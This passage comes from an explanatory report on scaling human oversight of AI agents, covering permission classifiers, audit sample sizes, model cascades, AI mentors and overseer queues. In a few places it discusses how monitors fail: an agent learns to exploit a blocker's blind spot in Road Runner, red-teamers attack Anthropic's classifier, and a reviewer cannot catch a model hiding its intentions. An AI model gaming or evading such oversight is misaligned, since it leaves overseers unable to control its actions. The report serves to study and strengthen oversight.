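An independent test produced much worse results than Anthropic's. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code tasks such as cleaning up branches or cancelling jobs, often without making clear which ones the user meant. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Some of the misses may be file edits that the classifier never checks, and the test focused on ambiguous requests. A company whose staff write vague instructions should still expect more misses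 than Anthropic's figures suggest.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It reported in August that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than it looks because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task, and an AI model graded the harm.

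### What an audit can establish

If the predictor is wrong in a share p of cases, the chance that n random audits find no error is (1 − p)^n. At an error rate of 1%, 300 audits would find nothing only 4.9% of the time. If 300 audits find no errors, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. In general it needs about 3/p audits without an error:

| Random audits, no errors found | Error rate is probably below | Overseers' time at two minutes each | Errors still possible in a million decisions |
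|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 hours | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 hours | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 333 hours | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 hours | 100 |

If the sample contains one error, the company would need about 470 audits instead of 300 to support an error rate below 1%.

These figures assume that the auditors notice every error. If they caught only 13.6% of errors, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers caught, 300 audits without an error would only support the claim that the error rate is below about 7%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how careful the audits are as well as how many there are. A company can measure what share of errors its auditors catch by mixing in cases with known answers.

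At the 0.8% rate in Anthropic's data, a million decisions would include about 8,000 irreversible ones. With the 10,000 answers set aside for audits, overseers could check all the irreversible decisions before the agent acts and still audit about 2,000 of the rest at random.

### Correcting many predictions with a few human answers

Audits can also correct a statistic based on the predictor's answers. Suppose the company wants to know what share of a million decisions its overseers would object to, and the predictor flags 3.0% of them. In a random sample of 1,000, the overseers object to 40 decisions and the predictor flags 28, so the predictor's rate in the sample is 1.2 percentage points too low. Adding that difference to 3.0% gives a corrected estimate of 4.2%.

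This method is prediction-powered inference:

corrected estimate = predictor's average over all cases + average of (human answer − predicted answer) over the audited cases

As *PERRY* (2025) explains, the first term is precise because it covers many cases, and the second removes the predictor's bias. If the overseers and the predictor disagree on 16 of the 1,000 decisions, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. An estimate from the 1,000 human answers alone would have a margin of 1.2 points, and the company would need about 2,400 human answers to match the corrected estimate's precision.

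A poor predictor can make the estimate less precise, so *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) multiplies the predictions by an adjustable weight. With a suitable weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human answers alone. Leaving out the correction is much riskier. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), a confidence interval computed by treating the predictions as correct did not contain the true value.

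The correction applies only to the average and doesn't fix individual wrong decisions. It also doesn't help the company count rare disasters that the predictor never recognizes, so the audit sizes in the table still apply to those.

### New kinds of case

A predictor can be confident and wrong about a case unlike any in its training data. The description of a case may also leave out information the predictor needs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because its effect depends on a file in the project. A classifier that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

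Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and gives a language model a short report of what changed. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them and otherwise restores the earlier state. On tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, 7.8% of runs ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool. Wu and colleagues built that benchmark themselves, but Caper also did best on an existing one, with harm in 6.7% of runs against at least 14.8%. Caper can't reverse anything that leaves the isolated copy, such as an email, so it cuts off network access during the trial run.

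When a trial run is impossible, Saunders and colleagues propose blocking any action that leads to an unfamiliar situation until a person has judged the action. Their original experiment had only one period of human oversight, and they suggest adding more as the agent reaches new situations.

### Agents that exploit the predictor

A reinforcement-learning agent tries many actions, and if the predictor wrongly permits one that earns a high reward, the agent will learn to repeat it. In Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level than by moving on to the second. An early version of the predictor blocked the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the predictor didn't detect the danger. The death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent.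 An error rate measured on an agent's past behaviour doesn't cover what it learns next, so an audit shortly before this would have missed the problem.

Continued human labelling during training reduces this risk, as in the Pong experiment. For deployed agents, developers can search for weaknesses first. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples. After Anthropic strengthened it, the classifier missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%. Claude Code and Codex both stop an agent after repeated refusals, which limits how many variations it can try. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer offers no guarantee and isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

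### Copied mistakes

A predictor learns the overseers' mistakes along with their judgment. After the Road Runner blocker failed, Saunders and colleagues looked through its 20,000 training frames and spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels. Retraining then reduced deaths per frame from 0.002 to 0.0001, making the corrections one of the most productive uses of human time in these experiments. Overseers can find likely mistakes quickly by checking where the trained predictor disagrees with its training labels.

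Approval fatigue is harder to correct because the mistakes are all of one kind: people approve actions they should reject. A predictor trained on Claude Code users' answers could match 97% of them by approving everything. Developers would do better to train it on fewer cases that people had time to consider, and to get a second opinion on the dangerous ones.

### Overseers who change their minds

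A predictor trained on an overseer's past answers will keep applying them after the overseer's view changes. Random audits will eventually reveal this, but overseers' answers are noisy, so one disagreement proves little. Suppose a company's overseers normally disagree with the predictor in 2% of audits and the rate rises to 5%. The company needs roughly 300 audits to detect the change reliably. If it audits 1% of decisions, its agents will have made about 30,000 decisions by then, including about 900 more mistakes than at the old rate.

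Having the manager announce the change takes much less effort. Developers can then discard or relabel the old answers that conflict with the new limit. If the predictor is a language model that works from written rules, as in auto mode, someone can just edit the rule.

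## Passing questions from cheap AI advisers to stronger models and then to people

A predictor that is unsure of an answer can send the query straight to a person, but a stronger model may be able to settle it for much less. A cascade is a series of advisers ordered by price. The first adviser answers the question and attaches a confidence score. If the score reaches a threshold, the agent uses the answer. Otherwise it escalates the question to the next adviser, and the last adviser has to answer whatever arrives. With three advisers, a question costs on average:

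expected cost = first price + chance of reaching the second × second price + chance of reaching the third × third price

Suppose a company's agents ask 10,000 questions a day. A cheap model settles 90% of them, a strong model settles 90% of the rest, and people take the last 100:

| Adviser | Questions received | Price per question | Cost per day | Wrong answers that reach no person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
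| Cheap model | 10,000 | $0.001 | $10 | 45 |
| Strong model | 1,000 | $0.05 | $50 | 9 |
| People | 100 | $5 | $500 | none |

The total cost is $560, compared with $50,000 if people answered every question. People see 1% of the questions but account for 89% of the cost. Halving the number of questions that reach them would save $250, while making both models free would save $60.

The last column assumes that the cheap model is wrong on 0.5% of the 9,000 questions it settles and the strong model on 1% of its 900. Hiring more people for the last stage wouldn't catch any of these 54 mistakes, because the models were confident enough not to pass those questions on. The cascade saves $49,440 a day, or about $916 for each mistake. If people would have answered all 54 correctly, the cascade is worthwhile only when a mistake costs less than $916 on average.

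### The early result

In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) built cascades that query up to three models in turn, chosen from 12 commercial language models. They trained a small model on labelled examples to score how likely each answer was to be right. For financial headlines, the system accepted the first model's answer if it scored above 0.96 and the second model's if it scored above 0.37. It sent the remaining headlines to GPT-4. This cost 80% less than using GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate. The cascade could be more accurate because cheaper models were right about some headlines that GPT-4 got wrong.

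When Chen and colleagues required a cascade only to match the best single model, it cost 98% less on the headlines, 73% less on legal rulings and 59% less on reading comprehension. The widely quoted 98% is the best of these three results. These savings exclude the cost of the labelled examples, which must resemble the questions the system will face later.

Cascades of AI judges have since produced savings in the same range. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the cascades matched the best language-model judge on seven test sets at 5.6% to 46.8% of its cost.

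### Setting the thresholds

A confidence score of 0.9 may mean that one model is right 95% of the time and another only 70%, so designers calibrate the scores first. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) used 100 questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts each raw score into a probability of being right. A sample of that size can correct gross overconfidence, but confirming an error rate as low as the cheap model's 0.5% would take about 600 answers without a mistake.

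Once the scores are probabilities, the value of information determines the threshold. If the next adviser is a person who always answers correctly, the agent should escalate when:

chance that the answer is wrong × cost of a mistake > cost of the person's answer

*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on content moderation, sets the cost of a human review at about 64% of the cost of a missed error. At that ratio, the system should accept without review any answer with more than a 36% chance of being right. If a review costs $5, the threshold rises to 95% when a mistake costs $100 and 99.5% when it costs $1,000.

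With several advisers, the thresholds affect one another, because each one changes which questions the later advisers receive. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, proves that in the best arrangement, an extra dollar spent on escalation brings the same gain in accuracy at every threshold. Suppose an extra dollar prevents 0.4 mistakes when spent on passing questions from the cheap model to the strong one, but only 0.1 when spent on passing questions from the strong model to people. A company should then raise the first threshold and lower the second until the two gains are equal. A search based on this rule came within 0.12 percentage points of the accuracy found by trying every combination of thresholds.

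### When to leave out an adviser

Without the cheap model, the strong model would receive all 10,000 questions, at a cost of $500. If it still passed 100 of them to people, the total would be $1,000, so the cheap model saves $440. The cheap model makes 45 mistakes on the 9,000 questions it answers. If the strong model would have made only 9 on the same questions, the cheap model causes 36 extra mistakes, or one for about every $12 it saves. If a mistake costs more than that, the company should leave the cheap model out.

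The strong model is easier to justify. Without it, people would have to answer 1,000 questions and the total cost would be $5,010. The model saves $4,450 and makes nine mistakes, or one for every $494 saved.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, found a much lower break-even point on hard mathematics problems. If delay cost nothing, a large model alone generally did better than a cascade once a mistake cost more than $0.10. The exception was a cascade starting with Llama 3.1 405B, which did better than the large model alone even when a mistake cost $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate than a smaller Llama model but better at recognizing its own mistakes, which matters more in a first adviser. It also graded all the answers, which may have slightly biased the results in its favor.

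Adding models beyond the second rarely helps. Bouchard tested eight models on five benchmarks and found that cascades of two were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model improved on this in only 17 of 135 comparisons, and never by more than 0.43 points. In simulations, a third model helped when the confidence scores were very good at separating a model's own right and wrong answers. The gain disappeared when the scores also reflected how hard a question was for every model, because the cascade then escalated many questions that the next model got wrong too. This argument doesn't extend to cascades that end with a person, who may know something that no model does, such as what the manager wants.

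An extra adviser can also be slow. In *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026), a language model reviewed 31% of 12,439 cases. This doubled the average cost and raised the average decision time from 0.1 to 6.6 seconds, while accuracy rose by 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A company can also keep an adviser but skip it for some questions. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, gave the earlier models a second, lower confidence threshold. If a model's confidence falls below it, the cascade abstains without passing the question to the stronger models. On average across six benchmarks, this reduced costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0% but increased the number of abstentions by 4.1%.

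If every abstention goes to a person, the same changes in the example would save about $8 in model fees but add about $20 of human time. They would also prevent about three of the 54 mistakes, so they would be worthwhile if a mistake costs more than about $5. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) describes a system that chooses the best next model after each answer, so it can skip models or change their order. This works well only if the system can estimate in advance how good each model's answer will be.

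### Cascades that end with a person

Fanconi and van der Schaar tested a cascade of a small Llama model, a larger one and a simulated human expert. The system consulted the expert when a model was too uncertain and used the expert's answers to adjust its thresholds. They set the penalty for consulting the expert at a tenth of the penalty for a mistake. Over 1,000 questions, the cascade had a lower total penalty than either model paired with the expert on three of four datasets. The fourth contained questions from US medical licensing exams, where the confidence scores were probably too poor to guide escalation. The expert's answers came from the answer key, so the test did not account for human error or fatigue.

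The larger model was also better than the smaller one at checking the smaller model's answers. These checks cost little because the larger model only has to read an answer and judge it. On the easiest dataset, having the larger model check answers gave 118% more accuracy per unit of cost than switching to it entirely. Having the smaller model check itself gave 4% less than switching. On the medical datasets, neither kind of check offered a clear advantage.

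Even a good check sends people many correct answers. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) calculates how much work reaches a reviewer from three numbers: how often work needs correction, how often the check catches work that does, and how often it flags good work by mistake. If 5% of answers are wrong, and the check flags 80% of those and 10% of the correct ones, 13.5% of all answers reach a person. About 70% of the flagged answers are correct, which makes approval fatigue more likely.

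### Agents that consult a stronger model

In a cascade, the stronger model takes over the question. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a tool that instead lets a cheaper agent keep control of the task and get advice from a stronger model. The adviser reads the work so far and returns a short plan or correction. The developer can cap the number of consultations. According to Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, Claude consults the adviser when, for example, it is about to commit to an approach, is stuck on a recurring error or is about to declare a task complete.

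In the company's own tests, the mid-priced model Sonnet solved 2.7 percentage points more coding problems with advice from the stronger Opus than it did alone, at 11.9% lower cost. Some of the saving may have come from a difference in setup, because Sonnet used extended reasoning only when it worked alone. The cheapest model, Haiku, improved from 19.7% to 41.2% on a web research test when it had an adviser.

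Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, compared ways of deciding when to consult. They paired a cheap Gemini model with a stronger one on 50 coding tasks:

| When the cheap agent gets advice | Tasks solved | Cost | Consultations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18% | $11.48 | 0 |
| At random points | 28% | $17.33 | 2.5 |
| When the agent system chooses | 29% | $15.77 | 0.4 |
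| By fixed rules, such as at the start and end | 41% | $21.50 | 2.8 |
| By a learned rule | 48% | $22.09 | 2.8 |
| Strong model does the whole task | 62% | $45.90 | none |

The learned rule depends only on how far the work has progressed, whether an error has appeared and whether the agent has already received advice. Agents that decided for themselves when to ask did so rarely and late, making 77% of their requests in the last third of the work. Agents can ignore even well-timed advice, and ignored advice was the main cause of 58% of the failures under the learned rule. On a more varied set of terminal tasks, agents using the learned rule solved no more tasks than those using the fixed rules.

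Other models ask too often. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) let models get help with multiple-choice questions in exchange for a score penalty. Even when the penalty was so large that asking was certain to lower their score, they asked between 20% and 96% of the time. A separate rule for when to ask is therefore safer than the model's own judgement.

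In the coding test, using the strong model throughout cost no more than about $3.40 for each extra task it solved. If a person has to finish every failed task, and their time costs more than $3.40 per task, the strong model alone is the better choice.

### AI mentors in place of people

The theorems on avoiding irreparable mistakes allow the mentor to be an AI, and the economic case for using one is strong. Ten human overseers could answer questions about only 0.04% of the decisions made by 10,000 agents. With an AI mentor that costs $0.05 a question, the agents could ask about 4% of their decisions, or 24,000 questions an hour, for $1,200 an hour. Having people answer the same questions at $5 each would cost $120,000 an hour. An AI mentor can also answer within seconds at any time of day.

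A lower query cost makes many more questions worth asking. In the earlier worked example, where a query cost 5, the agent should ask when the probability of safety is between 0.5 and 0.995. If a query costs 0.05, the agent should ask when that probability is between 0.005 and 0.99995, which is almost the entire range.

This calculation assumes the mentor is right. In *BaRe-Mem* (2026), an agent consults other models only if it estimates that this will be more accurate than working alone. A more capable agent needs more reliable advisers to benefit from advice. A mentor that improves today's agents could therefore make next year's agents worse unless the company replaces it.

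### How often models make the same mistakes

A mentor is most useful if it is right where the agent is wrong. Suppose agents would get 1% of the 24,000 questions they ask each hour wrong, which is 240 mistakes. If the mentor misses 5% of those mistakes, 12 an hour go uncorrected. If it shares the agents' misconceptions and misses half of them, 120 go uncorrected, even though it may look very accurate on other questions.

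Measurements suggest that models often make the same mistakes. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

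*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. A model from Google and one from the company Writer did so on more than 99%, though the researchers knew of no public link between them. Choosing a mentor from a different developer therefore doesn't guarantee independent mistakes. More accurate models also had more similar errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that mistakes become more similar as capabilities increase. A better mentor may make fewer mistakes but have more of them in common with the agents it advises.

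Cascades also work less well when both models tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose a cheap model is wrong on 10% of questions and escalates 20% of all questions, including four-fifths of the ones it gets wrong. The strong model would be wrong on 4% of all questions if it answered them alone. If its mistakes are spread evenly across the questions, the cascade is wrong on 2.8%, which is better than the strong model alone. If three-quarters of its mistakes are on the escalated questions, the cascade is wrong on 5%, which is worse.

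Before choosing a mentor, a company can test it and the agent on the same cases. A suitable measure from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) is the number of cases where both models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number where at least one is wrong. If at least one is wrong on 20 cases and both give the same wrong answer on eight of them, the result is 40%.

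*Trust or Escalate* (2024) comes closest to an AI mentor with a formal guarantee. It uses a cascade of AI judges, with a rule for when to trust each judge, and guarantees a level of agreement with human judgements. The guarantee is useful for comparing answers, but a mentor that agrees with people 99% of the time could still be wrong in the few cases that matter most.

### Whether the mentor is safe

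Even in theory, an agent becomes only about as safe as its mentor. If an AI mentor approves one disastrous action in every 100,000 questions, agents that together ask 24,000 questions an hour will receive one about every four hours. Human overseers also make serious mistakes, but each mistake usually affects only a few agents, while an AI mentor's mistake can spread to all 10,000 agents.

The mentor also has to judge what the agent tells it. An agent that has misunderstood its task may describe a dangerous action as routine, and its request may include text from a malicious web page. The mentor should therefore be able to check the facts itself, for example by looking up which database a command would delete. It shouldn't be able to carry out the action, so that a compromised mentor can give bad advice but can't act on it. People still need to audit its answers, including the confident ones.

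### Questions reserved for people

Some questions should go to a person however confident the models are. A model may predict with 99.9% confidence that a patient would agree to an operation, but that prediction doesn't give the surgeon permission to operate. Consent comes from the patient's own decision, and the patient is free to refuse.

Some questions about values also have no existing answer for a model to predict. A manager deciding how much risk of a late delivery to accept, for example, may be weighing the options for the first time. If she has already set a general policy, a model can apply it to ordinary orders, but she should decide whether to change it. The law can also require a person's judgement. The EU AI Act requires two qualified people to confirm most biometric matches, and an AI's approval wouldn't meet that requirement even if the AI were more accurate than they are.

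A company has to identify these questions before they enter the cascade, because a confidence threshold would let a model answer them whenever it was confident enough. The simplest way is to write rules based on the type of action. If 1% of the 10,000 daily questions go directly to people, the total cost nearly doubles, from $560 to about $1,054.

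## Queues, priorities and matching questions to overseers

A cascade settles most questions without a person, but the ones it passes on arrive irregularly. Five agents may ask in the same minute and none in the next half hour. If every overseer is busy when a query arrives, the query joins a queue, and the agent has to wait or carry on without an answer.

### How waiting grows with load

The length of the wait depends on the arrival rate (the number of queries an hour), the service time and the number of overseers. Suppose one overseer takes two minutes over an average query and can therefore answer 30 an hour. If 24 queries arrive an hour, utilization is 80%. The overseer is free for a fifth of the time, yet the average query waits 8 minutes before the overseer starts on it. If λ is the arrival rate and μ is the number of queries one overseer can answer in an hour, then for a single overseer:

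average wait in hours = utilization ÷ (μ − λ)

At 28.5 arrivals an hour, utilization is 95% and the average wait is 38 minutes. Arrivals have risen only 19% from 24 an hour, but the overseer can now work off a backlog at 1.5 queries an hour instead of 6.

Ten overseers who share one queue do much better at the same utilization, because a query waits only if all ten are busy. The Erlang C formula gives the probability of this. With m overseers and a = λ/μ:

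C = X ÷ (X + the sum of aᵏ/k! for k from 0 to m − 1), where X = (aᵐ/m!) × m/(m − a)

average wait in hours = C ÷ (mμ − λ)

With 240 arrivals an hour, C is 41% and the average wait is about 25 seconds. The advantage of pooling persists at higher loads:

| Utilization | Average wait, one overseer | Average wait, ten overseers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.7 minutes | 9 seconds |
| 80% | 8 minutes | 25 seconds |
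| 90% | 18 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 95% | 38 minutes | 3.3 minutes |

A large pool of overseers could apparently be busy 90% of the time without keeping agents waiting long, but their answers might get worse. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse.

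These formulas assume that queries arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that most take little time but a few take much longer. If every query took exactly two minutes, the single overseer's 8-minute average wait would fall to 4 minutes. If nine in ten took one minute and the rest took 11 minutes, the average service time would still be two minutes, but the average wait would rise to 13 minutes. The formulas overstate the wait in a small fleet whose agents stop while they wait, because a stopped agent asks no more questions.

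In a surge, queries no longer arrive independently. If 300 agents ask at once, ten overseers who normally work at 80% utilization can spare only 60 answers an hour, so clearing the backlog takes about five hours. At 95% utilization, it takes 20. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robots that learn with occasional human help, estimates that one operator shared by ten robots would be busy only 8.5% to 31% of the time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. It suggests staggering the robots' schedules, though nobody has tested this on the fleet it describes.

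### Who gets the first answer

Answering queries in order of arrival is simple, and no query waits forever. But an overseer can often reduce the total harm from waiting by choosing a different order. Suppose two queries are waiting. They take s₁ and s₂ minutes to answer, and each minute of delay does c₁ units of harm for query 1 and c₂ for query 2. Answering query 1 first delays query 2 by s₁ minutes, which does c₂s₁ units of harm. Answering query 2 first delays query 1 by s₂ minutes, which does c₁s₂. Query 1 should therefore go first if c₁/s₁ is larger than c₂/s₂.

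The c-mu rule ranks queries by the loss each minute of delay causes, divided by the time needed to answer. It minimizes the total loss from delay for a group of waiting queries if each query's loss grows at a constant rate and none has a deadline. When all answers take equally long, the most urgent query goes first.

Other rules put the nearest deadline first, or the query where help is expected to bring the largest benefit. Suppose three queries are waiting for one overseer:

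| Query | Arrived | Time to answer | Cost of delay | Deadline | Benefit if answered in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | first | 10 minutes | $2 a minute | in 15 minutes | $500 |
| Refund | second | 2 minutes | $1 a minute | in 8 minutes | $20 |
| Shipment | third | 4 minutes | $4 a minute | in 60 minutes | $50 |

If a deadline passes, the agent acts without an answer and loses the benefit. Each rule gives a different order:

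| Rule | Order | Cost of delay | Benefit lost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | contract, refund, shipment | $84 | $20 | $104 |
| c-mu | shipment, refund, contract | $52 | $500 | $552 |
| Nearest deadline | refund, contract, shipment | $90 | none | $90 |
| Largest benefit | contract, shipment, refund | $84 | $20 | $104 |

The c-mu rule does worst because it ignores deadlines, and the overseer is still reading the contract when time runs out. The nearest-deadline rule meets all three deadlines, but it would put a trivial query ahead of an important one whenever the trivial one was due sooner. None of the rules produces the best order, which is shipment, contract, refund, with a total loss of $72. A computer can find it by checking all six orders, but ten queries can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

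Priorities also shift waiting time from some agents to others. If a fifth of the queries to the single overseer at 80% utilization are urgent and go first, the urgent queries wait 1.9 minutes on average and the others wait 9.5. The average over all queries is still 8 minutes.

The best order is harder to find if agents can look for the answer themselves while they wait. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking that scores each agent separately is then always optimal, because the best choice depends on every other waiting question. Their method calculates the exact cost of each pair of tasks when they share one person, then subtracts the cost of the same two tasks when each has its own person. It uses these differences, which measure the added cost of sharing a person's attention, to estimate the cost of each possible plan.

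In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the method's average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% lower than under three common rules for when to ask. To use the method, a company would have to estimate from past searches how likely each search is to succeed.

### How many robots one person can handle

Robotics researchers have studied the same shortage of attention by measuring fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), propose the formula:

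fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot works effectively after an instruction, and interaction time is how long the person spends on the robot each time. A robot that works for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of attention has a fan-out of five.

Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people race to find targets in simulated mazes, each with 18 robots. People kept an average of 1.5 robots active when the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 when the robots could bounce off obstacles, and 5.1 when they could plan a way around them. With fewer obstacles, the average for the planning robots rose to 9.1.

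Much of the interaction happens in a person's head, so the researchers calculated interaction time from the formula instead of measuring it. Interaction time was about the same for all three kinds of robot, as expected with identical controls. It rose by 25% to 46% on a smaller screen that people had to scroll, so a better interface can increase fan-out even if the robots don't improve. The formula worked less well when people could barely keep one robot busy.

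It also leaves out the time robots spend waiting. Cummings and Mitchell start from a closely related formula and add this time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. With a neglect time of ten minutes and an interaction time of two, one person could handle six robots if none had to wait. If each robot had to wait three minutes for attention, one person could handle only three.

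In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, but 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed the problem. Including waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped the operator. Only three people used each version of the software, so these percentages are rough. A help-seeking agent can avoid the longer kind of wait by alerting the operator, but only if it detects the problem.

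*HELP* (2026) describes a system in which two people supervise twelve robots. A floor operator watches the robots and resets them when necessary, while a teleoperator takes control remotely. When the floor operator or a predictive model identifies a robot that needs a takeover, the system notifies the teleoperator and switches to that robot's camera. The teleoperator therefore doesn't have to walk between robots or watch all twelve.

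### Choosing which robot to help

A person can compare the situations of a few robots but not of dozens. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, trained a model to make the comparison. The user first managed four robots and chose which one to control at each moment. The model learned to give each robot's situation a score that explained those choices:

chance of choosing a robot = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all robots

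The model then chose among twelve robots on the user's behalf. In simulation, it matched the ideal choice 79% of the time. A simpler model did so only 32% of the time, because it treated every robot the user hadn't chosen as not needing help, when the chosen robot may just have needed it more.

In a study with 12 people, choosing the robot automatically significantly improved the combined performance of the person and the robots. An earlier version only highlighted the recommended robot. This tended to confuse people, and they preferred the system to switch for them.

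Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, calculate priorities directly from each robot's chances of success and failure. They treat assigning operators as a restless bandit, a problem of choosing among options that keep changing whether or not anyone attends to them. Each robot's priority is its Whittle index, the hypothetical fee for an operator's help at which getting help and going without it would be equally good. The available operators go to the robots with the highest indices.

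The calculation treats each robot separately, so it stays fast as the fleet grows. With nine robots and three operators, choosing which robots to help took about two microseconds, compared with 62 seconds for a method that looked two steps ahead. In tests with up to four robots and two operators, the faster method's results stayed within 13% of the optimum. In larger simulations, it beat every alternative the researchers could run. The worst rule was to help only robots that were already stuck, which misses the chance to prevent a failure.

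The index exists only if raising the fee never makes help worthwhile in a situation where it wasn't before. Between 94% and 99.9% of randomly generated problems met this condition, depending on the weight given to future costs. The method also needs known probabilities of success and failure, which a new fleet won't have.

Helping a robot can also improve the whole fleet if all the robots learn from the person's actions. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, measure the result as return on human effort. With N robots and M people, ignoring a small correction that avoids division by zero:

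return on human effort = (M ÷ N) × total reward ÷ total time people spend helping

Their method assigns people first to robots that are stuck, then to those uncertain what to do, and then to those at high risk of getting stuck. Early in training, it leaves stuck robots idle so that people spend their time demonstrating the task instead of resetting robots that will soon fail again. Each demonstration also has a minimum length to keep people from constantly switching between robots.

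The main experiments used 100 simulated robots, with ten trained programs replacing human supervisors. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four legs and turning a cube in a robotic hand. The method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives, but it didn't always produce the most capable robots. In a later test without demonstrations, robotic hands trained with it succeeded 6,033 times, compared with 7,360 for hands trained with random assignment.

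In the walking tasks, a single supervisor could not keep up with the resets, while 50 supervisors achieved about as much as 25. The method's advantage was small when Hoque and colleagues tested it with four real robot arms and two people. They suggest that people may choose any of several equally good moves, which makes a robot appear uncertain when it doesn't need help.

Return on human effort counts only the time people spend helping, which is a drawback for a company that pays its overseers by the hour. Doubling the staff without changing the total amount of help or the reward would double the score. The simulations also assumed that people switch between robots instantly and are fully aware of each one's situation. The waits that Cummings and Mitchell measured suggest that real supervisors would do worse.

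The more recent *FleetAgent* (2026) uses compact messages from autonomous vehicles to identify which vehicles are likely to need an operator before a person has to look at them. It also explains the vehicles' planned behaviour so that the operator can assess it quickly.

### Matching questions to expertise

The rules so far treat all overseers as equally good. If some know more about contracts and others about refunds, sending each query to a specialist should improve the answers. But it also splits the pool of overseers, so a contract query may wait while a refund specialist sits idle.

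Suppose the ten overseers at 80% utilization split into five pairs, each with its own subject and an equal share of the queries. The average wait rises from 25 seconds to about three and a half minutes. If each minute of waiting costs $2, the split adds about $6.30 per query. If the split reduces wrong answers from 5% to 2%, it is worthwhile when a mistake costs more than about $210. Specialists may also work faster. If they needed 90 seconds per query instead of two minutes, the average wait would be about 51 seconds.

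Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found that task specialization was correlated with performance in teams of operators who supervised many robots. Specialization may not have been the cause, since better teams may also divide their work more clearly. Their simulations also suggest that operators may be more effective when they work below maximum capacity.

Cross-training preserves part of the benefit of pooling while requiring everyone to know two subjects instead of five. Each pair could learn one other pair's subject, so that the five subjects form a loop. Each pair can normally answer 60 queries an hour and receives 48. If contract queries rise to 70 an hour, the contract specialists alone would fall behind by ten an hour. The pair that has also learned contracts can take those ten, and can pass some of its own queries to the next pair if its queue grows. A company can also let a query wait a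 few minutes for a specialist and then send it to anyone who is free, provided a generalist's answer would be good enough.

Software can learn which people are good at which questions, but it has to account for how much each can do. Suppose 50 contract queries and 50 refund queries arrive each day, and two overseers can answer 50 queries each:

| Overseer | Right on contracts | Right on refunds |
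|---|---|---|
| Ana | 98% | 97% |
| Ben | 80% | 95% |

Ana is better at both, so a system that picked the best person for each query would send her all 100. If she takes the contracts and Ben takes the refunds, they can expect 96.5 right answers, compared with 88.5 if they swap. The system can find the better division by setting a threshold that accounts for the value of Ana's time, and sending her a query only when her advantage over Ben exceeds it. Any threshold between 2 and 18 percentage points produces this division.

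Researchers call the general problem learning to defer. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits how many cases each person can receive in each period, such as a day. With only a monthly limit, someone could still receive most of a month's cases in one week.

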